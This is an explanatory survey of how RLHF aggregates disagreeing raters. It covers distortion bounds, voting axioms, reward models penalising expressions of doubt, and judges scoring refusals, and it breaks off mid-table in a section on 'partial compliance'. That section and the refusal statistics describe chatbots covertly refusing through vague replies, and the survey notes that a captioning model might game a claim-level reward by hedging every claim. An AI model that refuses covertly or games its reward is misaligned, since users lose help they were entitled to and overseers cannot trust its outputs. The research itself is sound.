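
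### How much average value can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses distortion, a quantity from voting theory, to measure what raters lose when training favours the wrong answer. Distortion is the average value of the best possible output divided by the average value of the output that training produces, in the worst case over all populations of raters. A distortion of 1 means no loss, while 2 means that training might deliver only half of the possible value.

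In their model, each rater values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry formula. A number η sets how reliably the choices follow the values. No method that sees a single comparison from each rater can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

even with an unlimited number of raters. For Borda count, and so for Bradley-Terry training that is free to move the language model as far as it likes, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit of *D*(η) squared.

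| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for Borda count is below that limit, but for large η it is at least about η, which is twice the unavoidable loss.

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable, because their labels reveal less about how strong their preferences are. A rater who sometimes picks the worse answer does so more often when the two answers are close, so the rate of these mistakes indicates the strength of the preference. A rater who never makes mistakes gives the same label whether the preference is slight or strong.

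Suppose that η is 5 and that a fifth of raters value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. (The numbers are invented, but the construction follows the proof by Gölz and colleagues.) The special answer and every other answer then each win almost exactly 50% of their comparisons. The special answer has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but the comparisons don't reveal this difference. If slightly fewer raters valued the special answer, it would lose to every bland alternative.

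The penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the loss much larger. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard RLHF can then grow exponentially with η. Their proof uses three answers, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose η is 5, and 95% of raters value answer *c* at 1, *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0, while the other 5% value only *b*. When raters compare *a* and *b* directly, 69% of choices go to *a*. But if *c* appears in the comparison data 100 times as often as *a* or *b*, nearly all the evidence about *a* and *b* comes from comparisons with *c*. Answer *b* wins 5.6% of its comparisons with *c*, mostly because of the 5% who value only *b*, while *a* wins 4.2%, so the reward model scores *b* above *a*.

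This mistake would be harmless if the language model could write *c*. But if the model almost never writes *c* and the penalty prevents it from moving that far, training can only favour *a* or *b*, and it favours the one with about a quarter of the average value. The mildly liked answer then loses to one that 95% of raters consider worthless, so pooled comparisons do not always favour the inoffensive option.

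Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that this exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and the answers that the language model writes before training. In a representative case, the distortion of a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards grows roughly as η times *B*, where *B* limits the logarithm of the mismatch. Because of the logarithm, an answer that is 10,000 times too common in the data counts only about twice as much as one that is 100 times too common. When the data and the starting model match, distortion grows in proportion to η, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that RLHF does not usually break down merely because users have different preferences.

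This strengthens the case for fresh comparison data. Developers who collect judgements on their own model's answers mostly avoid the larger losses they would risk by reusing comparisons of another model's answers. Fresh data does not remove the *D*(η) floor, so even a perfectly matched dataset would not reveal the special answer in the earlier example.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a language model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival model within the permitted drift. It does not score answers individually. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible distortion, *D*(η), however developers sample the pairs. If one answer beats every other by majority, Nash learning without a drift limit always gives that answer. It would therefore choose L over M in the near-copy example, and the divisive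 answer over the mild one in the example with values of 10 and 0. Under squared distance, it would choose the middle answer, which beats both extremes. It would still leave out the Pell Grant, because even the best worst-case guarantee does little for a minority outnumbered four to one.

A system that knows something about its users can give them different answers. If half of them value only answer A and half value only answer B, any fixed mixture has an average value of 0.5, while giving each group its favourite achieves 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups of users and tests its method on people's ratings of four coffees. The paper turns the ratings into one simulated comparison per person and uses held-out ratings to measure value. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08,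 compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Tastes in coffee are not political convictions, but both figures are modest, which shows that distortion in a real population can be far below the theoretical worst case.

The same mathematics applies to public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models, ranks the models with a single Bradley-Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked below it. They also worry about the site showing new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking depends on which models are compared with each other. A model that gives broadly acceptable answers could benefit from this system in the same way as a single such answer, though their results do not show that any actual model has.

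### Voting axioms and changes to the loss

Voting theorists also judge rules by axioms, requirements that a reasonable rule should meet for every possible set of voters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers A to B, then A gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward model reproduces that ranking.

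Borda count meets the Pareto requirement but can break majority consistency. It does so in the near-copy example, where majorities support the ranking L, M, *m*, R on every pair but Borda count puts M first. A developer who accepts majority consistency must treat M's win as an error. Others may think that an answer nobody ranks below second or third place deserves to win, and neither view can be proved correct.

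Actual reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because they compute scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues prove that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, training with Bradley-Terry or any similar loss can violate both axioms. The model may score B above A even though every rater prefers A.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain how this happens in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, using an example with only one rater. Suppose the features are caution and accuracy (illustrative labels, since the paper doesn't name them), and the rater cares five times as much about accuracy as about caution. There are three answers: a baseline, one that is much more cautious than the baseline and equally accurate, and one that is slightly less cautious and slightly more accurate. The rater prefers the slightly more accurate answer to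 the baseline. But if the total size of the weights is capped, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on caution, because the answers differ most in caution. The reward model then ranks the baseline above the more accurate answer.

When there are several raters, their disagreements penalise large weights, which has a similar effect to an explicit cap, so no cap is necessary. If the answers in a reward model's training data differed more in caution than in accuracy, the model could in principle learn to favour cautious answers in this way, even though its raters cared mainly about accuracy.

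More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto violations remain possible when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and limited weights. The proofs do not show how common these violations are. They also note that large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously, and consider the Pareto axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty.

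Some changes to the training procedure restore one or both axioms. Ge and colleagues show that a loss based on the majority's choice for each pair guarantees majority consistency, but that any weighted-sum model that uses only majorities must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. Their variant of Copeland's rule satisfies both axioms. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. Under suitable assumptions, weighted-sum models satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared answers are equally large and point evenly in all directions, though they can still violate majority consistency. In the caution example, the data would need to include as many large differences in accuracy as in caution.

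None of these repairs specifically prevents hedging. Majority-based losses and Nash learning remove the bonus that a compromise gets from easy wins, but they still select a compromise that beats its rivals. Other changes increase a compromise's advantage. For example, if the reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer, developers can penalise divisive answers.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

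A developer might want compromises to win. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to every rater with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but multiplying one rater's value from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. A developer who maximises the product of all raters' values, known as Nash welfare, would therefore choose the compromise.

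With one comparison per rater, however, a developer cannot tell whether a 50–50 split comes from people who barely care or from two camps with strong and opposite views. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two answers, one of which is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the raters value the other answer at 3 and half at −1, for a mean of 1. In another population, the values are 1 and −3, for a mean of −1. Both populations split evenly, so any method that uses only the comparisons must rank the answers the same way in both, and in one population that ranking will disagree with the mean values.

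Collecting more comparisons of this kind would not help, but different data might. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons from each rater can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, under some assumptions about its structure. How long raters take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel. Ratings of single answers measure strength of preference more directly, if people use the scale in similar ways.

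The mathematical results depend on what is assumed about raters' preferences. For example, dislike of a political answer might grow with the square of its distance from the rater's own view or with the square root, and which is true has to be measured. Two-sided answers are also hard to model because they have no obvious place on the line. A gun owner might see a summary of both positions as halfway to the other side, as a fair account, or as a refusal to answer. Each reading implies a different win rate, and only the judgements of real raters, or of reward models trained on them, can show which is most common.

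## How reward models score expressions of uncertainty

Researchers test whether a reward model penalises expressions of uncertainty by scoring the same answer twice, once stated plainly and once with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". On questions with a correct answer, most of the reward models they have tested score the plain version higher, often even when the answer is wrong. These tests concern only uncertainty wording and do not involve people with opposing values, so they do not measure how reward models score midpoint or two-sided answers.

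### The 2024 findings

Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, built on the small language model DeBERTa. They used questions about the capitals of countries, with replies that drew on 30 common phrases. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful replies corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain one.

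Zhou and colleagues describe the scored reply in the test as the phrase alone, such as "I think it's", with no capital city after it. An uncertain fragment like this might score lower than a complete sentence that expresses the same doubt.

Zhou and colleagues counted phrases expressing doubt or emphasis in four datasets that OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model. Doubtful phrases appeared in 5.02% of the texts that lost a comparison and 4.47% of those that won. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common among the losers (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters seemed to dislike doubt but not to favour emphasis. However, the counts do not control for content, so doubtful texts may have lost because they were wrong. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine language models, 32% of the doubtful answers were correct, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones.

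Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects reward models' scores when the content of an answer stays the same. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models in which one answer of each pair counts as better, and added a line to each answer stating a confidence from 0 to 10. They then compared each answer's score with a high number (7 to 10) to its score with a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher score, for both the better and the worse answers. When the better answer had the low number and the worse answer had the high one, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they had without numbers.

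Leng and colleagues also showed that this preference carries over to a language model trained with the reward model. They fine-tuned a reward model on pairs of identical answers that differed only in stated confidence, so that it scored high confidence higher on good answers and low confidence higher on bad ones. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the same prompts, once with the original reward model and once with the corrected one. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 22 points with the original reward model and 12 with the corrected one. Accuracy was 77% with both.

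Their other method leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses the score. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and then computes

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

where *r̂* is the bare answer's score, *r̄* is a running average of recent scores and *s* is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above the average gains another point if the language model states full confidence and loses a point if it states none. For an answer 1 point below the average, the effects are reversed. Stated confidence becomes a bet on the answer's score, and on CommonsenseQA this reduced the gap to 5 points. The method treats an above-average score as a sign of a good answer, which could fail when a correct answer to a hard question scores lower than a mediocre answer to an easy one.

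### Five reward models in 2026

*One Bias After Another* repeats the comparison with complete answers and stronger reward models. It tests the same DeBERTa model as Zhou and colleagues, three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the paper came out. The questions come from four datasets covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer appears both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

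The paper also defines how a good reward model should rank answers, with a direct right answer scoring highest, followed by a hesitant right answer, a hesitant wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. By this standard, a reward model may slightly penalise hesitation over a right answer, but it should never score a direct wrong answer above a hesitant one.

The table gives simple averages over the four datasets, calculated from the paper's figures.

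| Reward model | Direct right answer beats direct wrong one | Hesitant right answer beats direct wrong one | Hesitant wrong answer beats direct wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 5% |

When the right answer was hesitant and the wrong one direct, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, from about 66% to 44%, so they scored the wrong answer higher more often than the right one. The drop was not much smaller for better reward models. Skywork-Llama-8B lost 27 points. DeBERTa lost only 9, but its accuracy on these questions was already at chance level, which left less room for a drop.

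A penalty for doubt would make sense if it depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. *One Bias After Another* tests this on questions where a reward model scored the direct wrong answer above the direct right one. On these questions, expressing doubt about the right answer should raise its score. Yet the three Skywork models scored the direct version of the right answer higher in 79% to 100% of these cases, depending on the dataset.

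AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, a dataset of factual questions with believable wrong answers, where it scored hesitant wrong answers above direct wrong ones 63% of the time. It preferred the direct version of a right answer in 85% of the cases where it had ranked the answers correctly, but in only 24% of those where it had not. This is close to the behaviour recommended in the paper, and it appeared without any correction. On school mathematics, the same model preferred the direct version almost every time, so the penalty for hesitancy can depend on the kind of question as well as the model.

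Length is unlikely to explain most of the effect, although the hesitant version is seven words longer. The newer models also penalised long solutions in a separate test, but the difference in length there was far larger, about 480 words against about 170. DeBERTa strongly favoured the longer solutions in that test and still penalised hesitation.

### Removing the hedging direction

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. *One Bias After Another* averages the hidden states of many hesitant answers, subtracts the average for the direct versions, and rescales the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that represents hedging. The correction removes each hidden state's component along that direction before the model computes the score:

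$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, one for correctness and one for doubt, and the score was the first minus the second. A correct direct answer at (3, 0) would score 3, and the hesitant version at (3, 2) would score 1. Setting the second number to zero would give both answers a score of 3.

In the real models, the correction almost eliminated the penalty. The loss of accuracy from hesitation fell from 27.1 points to 0.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B and from 22.6 to 0.5 for the AllenAI model. For DeBERTa and the smallest Skywork model, hesitation now slightly increased accuracy. Hesitant wrong answers scored higher than direct wrong ones in 60% of Skywork-Llama-8B's comparisons, up from 5%.

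After the correction, the models' preference for direct answers depended more on whether they had ranked the answers correctly. On PlausibleQA, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the direct version of a right answer 74% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 23% when it had not, compared with 99% and 87% before the correction. The model's hidden states already contained information about which answers deserved confidence, but the general penalty on expressions of uncertainty had obscured it. The separation was weaker on school mathematics, where the same model still chose the direct version about half the time when it had the answer wrong.

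Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the correction, so the reward models ranked ordinary answers just as accurately without the penalty. The correction changed the preferred answer in 257 cases, and GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of both answers in each case from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, and the previously preferred ones averaged 2.40. The researchers had built the direction from a single stock phrase, but the correction also affected answers that did not contain that phrase.

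But the direction probably contains more than hedging. In one of the Skywork models, the average score gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 fell from 20.2 to 5.2 after the correction. The ranking barely changed, but RLHF uses the size of the gap as well as the order. A developer who kept the same β would push the language model towards good answers only about a quarter as strongly as before. *One Bias After Another* does not train a language model on the corrected scores, so the correction's effect on what a chatbot writes is unknown.

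A related test shows the danger of removing too much. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. Completely removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half left the Skywork-Llama-8B correlation unchanged. Some preference for confident answers is useful if the model mostly applies it to right answers.

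Rewards that don't penalise hedging may also encourage too much of it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, scores captions claim by claim, so a model might hedge every claim to raise its score. The method therefore allows each caption a number of uncertain phrases that grows with its length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each phrase over that limit. Five extra phrases reduce the reward to 61% of what it would have been.

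### Raters, training or the test itself

The penalty could come from raters, and experiments with people support this. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make some texts authoritative and others "cautious, defensive and uncertain". Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the texts for quality and assertiveness. The cautious texts got the lowest quality ratings, and assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68.

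Crowdworkers were also worse at spotting factual errors in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but when Hosking and colleagues checked a sample themselves, they found fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison of errors and report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions. But a model told to write as if it is unfamiliar with a topic may also write worse text, and a product description full of doubts does not serve its purpose. Hosking and colleagues also note that the correlation does not show whether assertiveness raises perceived quality or the reverse.

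Newer evidence suggests that telling raters what to value might not solve the problem. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people, collected in late 2023. About 60% of the conversations were about people's values or a controversial topic. Ratings were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and refusal language as with text measures of the qualities people had been asked about, such as factuality. People who said a quality mattered more to them did not give higher ratings to answers that scored better on the text measure for it. A rater who values honesty might still give a lower rating to an answer that admits uncertainty.

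Raters may penalise doubt because nothing happens to them if a confident answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran a trivia game in which players gained a point for relying on a correct AI answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero if they chose to look it up. Half the answers were wrong. Players, who had points at stake, benefited from expressions of doubt. When doubtful phrases appeared only on wrong answers and emphatic ones only on right answers, they made the correct choice 97% of the time. In another version, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds sounded certain, and players made the correct choice only 86% of the time in the later rounds, even though the wording was reliable again. When the five misleading answers were instead right answers that sounded doubtful, players recovered to 98% in the later rounds.

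Still, raters' preference seems too weak to explain the whole penalty. Doubtful phrases were only slightly more common in losing texts, while the DeBERTa model's scores implied that a plain reply would win almost every time. The model's scores also didn't match how people responded to confident phrasing. Players who saw only the opening of a reply relied on emphatic phrases 89% of the time and plain ones 86%, yet the model scored plain replies 3.2 points higher than emphatic ones. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally lack explicit confidence scores, so a reward model probably didn't learn from raters that "9" is better than "2", but extended the preference from something else in its training data.

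Training can exaggerate a weak pattern, for example when a majority vote turns a mild preference into a near-certain one, or when a reward model relies on whichever feature differs most between the answers in its data. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, offer some evidence that a small dataset can change a model's response to hedging. As a harmless comparison for an experiment on a different question, they trained Skywork-Llama-8B on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer always won. The winning answers also contained more hedging words, an average of 6.05 against 4.43 in the losing answers.

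Across 799 other pairs of advice, the correlation between the difference in hedging words and the difference in scores rose from 0.07 before training to 0.26 after. A higher correlation means a stronger tendency for the answer with more hedging words to score higher. Nobody had set the model up to reward hedging, so the change is consistent with the model learning to favour it as a side effect of training on the labels.

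However, politeness and length changed at the same time. The winning answers were 29% longer but contained only about 6% more hedging words per 100 tokens (4.4 against 4.1). They were also less specific, and 41% had an exclamation mark, while none of the losing answers did. In the example Puri and Prakash print, the losing answer is more hedged, with phrases such as "in many cases" and "it would often be advisable". The result shows that preference training can raise a model's sensitivity to hedging, but not that the extra hedging words caused the change.

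The original model's correlation of 0.07 means that, in advice of about 175 tokens, more hedging words did not go with lower scores. Yet the same model lost 27 points of accuracy when a short answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". Each pair of advice answers contained one harmful answer, so the model's strong penalty for harmful advice could have hidden a small one for hedging. Still, the difference between the two results suggests that part of the hedging penalty comes from the test format. "I'm not entirely sure" casts doubt on the whole of a one-line answer, whereas "this usually helps" in a paragraph of advice may just be accurate.

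The format cannot be the whole explanation, because the hedging direction also changed preferences among ordinary RewardBench 2 answers. Most likely, raters mildly dislike doubt, reward-model training strengthens that dislike, and the effect is strongest in short quiz answers. Models may also become reluctant to express doubt without human raters. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that 11 leading models, all trained partly on automatically checked answers, rarely declined to answer even when told the penalty for a wrong answer.

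### Why doubt and balance can score differently

A reward model that penalises uncertainty wording does not necessarily penalise two-sided answers, because an answer can present both sides without expressing doubt. For example, "Supporters point to gun deaths, and opponents point to self-defence" makes two plain, true claims about what people think. An answer can also express doubt while weakly taking one side, as in "I'm not sure, but stricter laws may reduce gun deaths".

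The two kinds of answer also affect raters differently. Doubt makes a factual answer less useful to everyone. On a value question, a two-sided answer can gain more from people who would hate a one-sided reply than it loses from people who would love one. Suppose six of ten raters support stricter gun laws. They give a one-sided argument for such laws a 5, and the other four give it a 1. All ten give a two-sided answer a 4, and adding "I'm not sure, but" costs any answer half a point. (The numbers are invented.)

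| | Stated plainly | With uncertainty wording |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Two-sided answer | 4.0 | 3.5 |

A reward model trained on these ratings would give lower scores to answers that express doubt and higher scores to balanced ones. If it were trained on pairwise labels, the balanced answer could score lower, because six of the ten raters prefer the one-sided argument. Expressing doubt would still lower the score of either answer.

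Measuring hedging with a word list can easily conflate doubt with balance. Two-sided answers often include claims that a policy "may" save lives or "could" restrict freedom, so counting such words in answers to political questions might suggest that reward models favour hedging when they actually favour coverage of both sides. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary doubt and balance independently, as in the table.

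Reward models may penalise doubt less on value questions, where "I'm not sure" may come across as modesty rather than a sign that the answer is wrong. The controlled tests by Zhou and colleagues and in *One Bias After Another* used questions with correct answers, so they cannot show whether the half-point penalty in the example is realistic for gun control.

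## How reward models score answers that raters disagree about

When raters disagree about which of two answers is better, a reward model could give both answers similar scores. In the most direct test, ordinary reward models favoured one answer almost as strongly as when raters agreed. In audits like this one, researchers score a fixed set of answers with a trained model and compare the scores with human judgements. The hedged answers in these audits are mostly non-answers, vague replies and replies that cover several readings of a question, with very few political compromises.

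### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for contested pairs of answers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose questions come mostly from real conversations with chatbots. They counted a pair as contested if raters chose different winners and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are contested. The public release of HelpSteer2 had left out pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers restored them.

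Three of the researchers then labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 contested pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair. Length and level of detail were the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting (20% and 32%), unclear questions (20% and 22%) and errors that some raters missed or forgave (14% and 24%) were also common. Refusals mattered mainly in MultiPref, where both answers were refusals in 20% of contested pairs.

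None of the ten causes is a clash of political values, although some of the refusals touch on one, so the results are only indirectly relevant to gun control. Hedging can also easily be confused with style. In one contested pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. A rater who prefers the long reply may want more detail and not mind that it makes no firm choice.

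### Firm scores on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, once on majority labels and once on every rater's label, and tested them on 500 new pairs of answers. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated scores, using squared error. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most raters saw a tie. The average difference was 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 on pairs where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. The model therefore scored strongly split pairs more like pairs with an agreed winner than like ties.

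Larger reward models also made confident predictions. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, and 76% on pairs that most raters called a tie.

Training on every label made the models less confident everywhere. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model's average probability for its preferred answer fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties, but the model did not get better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same general drop in confidence when they trained on soft labels. They explain that it helps so little because a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by narrowing the gap between two scores, and a narrow gap can also mean that everyone finds the answers about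 equally good.

This seems to conflict with the mathematics of pooled comparisons, where a split among raters brings the two answers' scores closer together. But that assumes the model can fit every pair separately. In practice, a reward model has to score new answers from their text, and it probably relies on features that raters usually preferred in training. If detailed answers won most of those comparisons, a detailed answer will score clearly higher even on a question where half the raters would prefer a two-sentence answer.

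### Reward models that predict disagreement

Zhang and colleagues built two reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer. The mean-and-variance model gives every answer a mean μ, for how much raters like it overall, and a standard deviation σ, for how much they differ. It then treats the difference between two answers' scores as a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

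The correlation ρ reflects that a rater tends to give similar answers similar scores. During training, ρ is proportional to the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

The model next turns this distribution into predicted labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. The same limits apply to negative differences. Training adjusts the means and deviations until the predicted share of each label matches its share among the raters' labels.

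In two invented pairs of answers, both answers have the same mean and ρ is zero. If every σ is 0.2, the model predicts 92% ties and almost no strong preferences. If every σ is 2, it predicts 14% ties and 60% strong preferences, split evenly between the two answers. An ordinary reward model would give both answers the same score in each case.

Zhang and colleagues flag contested pairs by computing |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ chosen on separate data. Low values suggest that raters will disagree.

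The five-class model scores one answer at a time and needs ratings like those in HelpSteer2. It predicts what share of raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and training again matches the predicted shares to the real ones. It ranks answers by their average predicted score and detects disagreement using the joint probability of the extreme scores, 1 and 5.

The detection score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy is the share of individual raters' choices that the model predicts correctly.

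| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Squared error, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five classes | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

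The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing at detecting contested pairs. Predicting a spread raised the detection score to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, with little or no loss of accuracy. An earlier mean-and-variance model by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which doesn't account for ties or the strength of preferences, reached 0.549 and 0.573 but was much less accurate. Even the best of these scores is modest, so a developer who used the five-class model to remove contested pairs would also remove many pairs that raters agreed on.

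The spread of scores is especially hard to learn from comparisons that record only a winner. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. They address this by adding two coarse labels per answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. For example, the thresholds for these labels might lie at 0 and 1 on the score scale. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the higher one, the normal distribution must have a mean and standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

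The method made reward models more accurate on standard tests. But the coarse labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the extra information about spread did not come from people.

### How model judges treat non-answers

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges to score an answer or choose between two. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge named a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs, 73% of agreed ones and 43% of those that raters called a tie. The judge could therefore detect answers of equal quality, but on this dataset it was no more likely to call a tie when raters disagreed. On HelpSteer2 it named a winner somewhat less often for contested pairs than for agreed ones (57% against 65%), though not for the most strongly contested pairs.

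Li and colleagues ran an untrained Gemma judge 30 times per pair and counted its votes. The vote shares were no closer to the simulated raters' split than the probabilities from a single run.

Language models can respond to human disagreement in other tasks. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) had models answer questions about court opinions and let them reply "hard to say". The models gave that reply more often on questions where three human annotators disagreed. Asking a model which answer is better may hide this sensitivity, because a model that expects people to disagree can still prefer one answer.

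The judge in Zhang and colleagues' study also clearly preferred some non-answers to others. The table covers contested MultiPref pairs whose prompts were written to provoke harmful replies. The first row compares compliance with refusal, and each of the other rows compares a refusal that has the row's feature with one that doesn't.

| Feature of the answer | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
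| Complies with the request | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| Refuses and recommends professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Refuses and proposes a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Refuses and criticises the request | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| States plainly that it cannot comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

A reply that says only "I don't take positions on political questions" is most like the last row. If the pattern also holds for politics, a model trained on such a judge would learn to avoid short refusals and to add advice to the refusals it still gives.

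When a request is unclear, a language model can ask what the user means or answer several readings of it. Zhang and colleagues took unclear prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that models should not simply fulfil, and had a judge score the replies out of 10. Replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while requests for clarification averaged 6.94. The comparison did not control for other differences between the replies, so the broader replies may also have been more informative. Scoring only one turn also disadvantages requests for clarification, because their benefit comes in the next reply.

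The same preferences affect public rankings of language models. Zhang and colleagues used their five-class model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, and read them. In 21, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge rated compliance higher every time. In six others, a model asked for clarification, and it lost in five. The sample is small and covers only the most divisive 5% of prompts, but a model that consistently refuses or asks questions in disputed cases would lose points for a policy that many raters support.

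A judge can also favour midpoint answers because it is instructed to. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the judge compares each reply with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample and gives the highest reward to replies midway between them. An evasive reply could also fall at the midpoint, so the judge scores helpfulness too, and an unhelpful reply gets no reward however balanced it is.

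### Partial compliance

A chatbot can refuse a request without saying so by giving a vague reply. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this partial compliance. For example, a chatbot asked how to prevent network intrusions might describe general security principles but leave out anything specific enough to act on.

In one study, 480 Americans received a question to ask a chatbot and a reason for asking it. The reason was harmless for half the questions (a security specialist protecting a company) and malicious for the other half (a hacker looking for ways round the defences). Participants then rated the chatbot's replies, 3,840 in total, on scales from 1 to 7.

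| Reply | Average satisfaction | Average perceived transparency |
|---|---|---|
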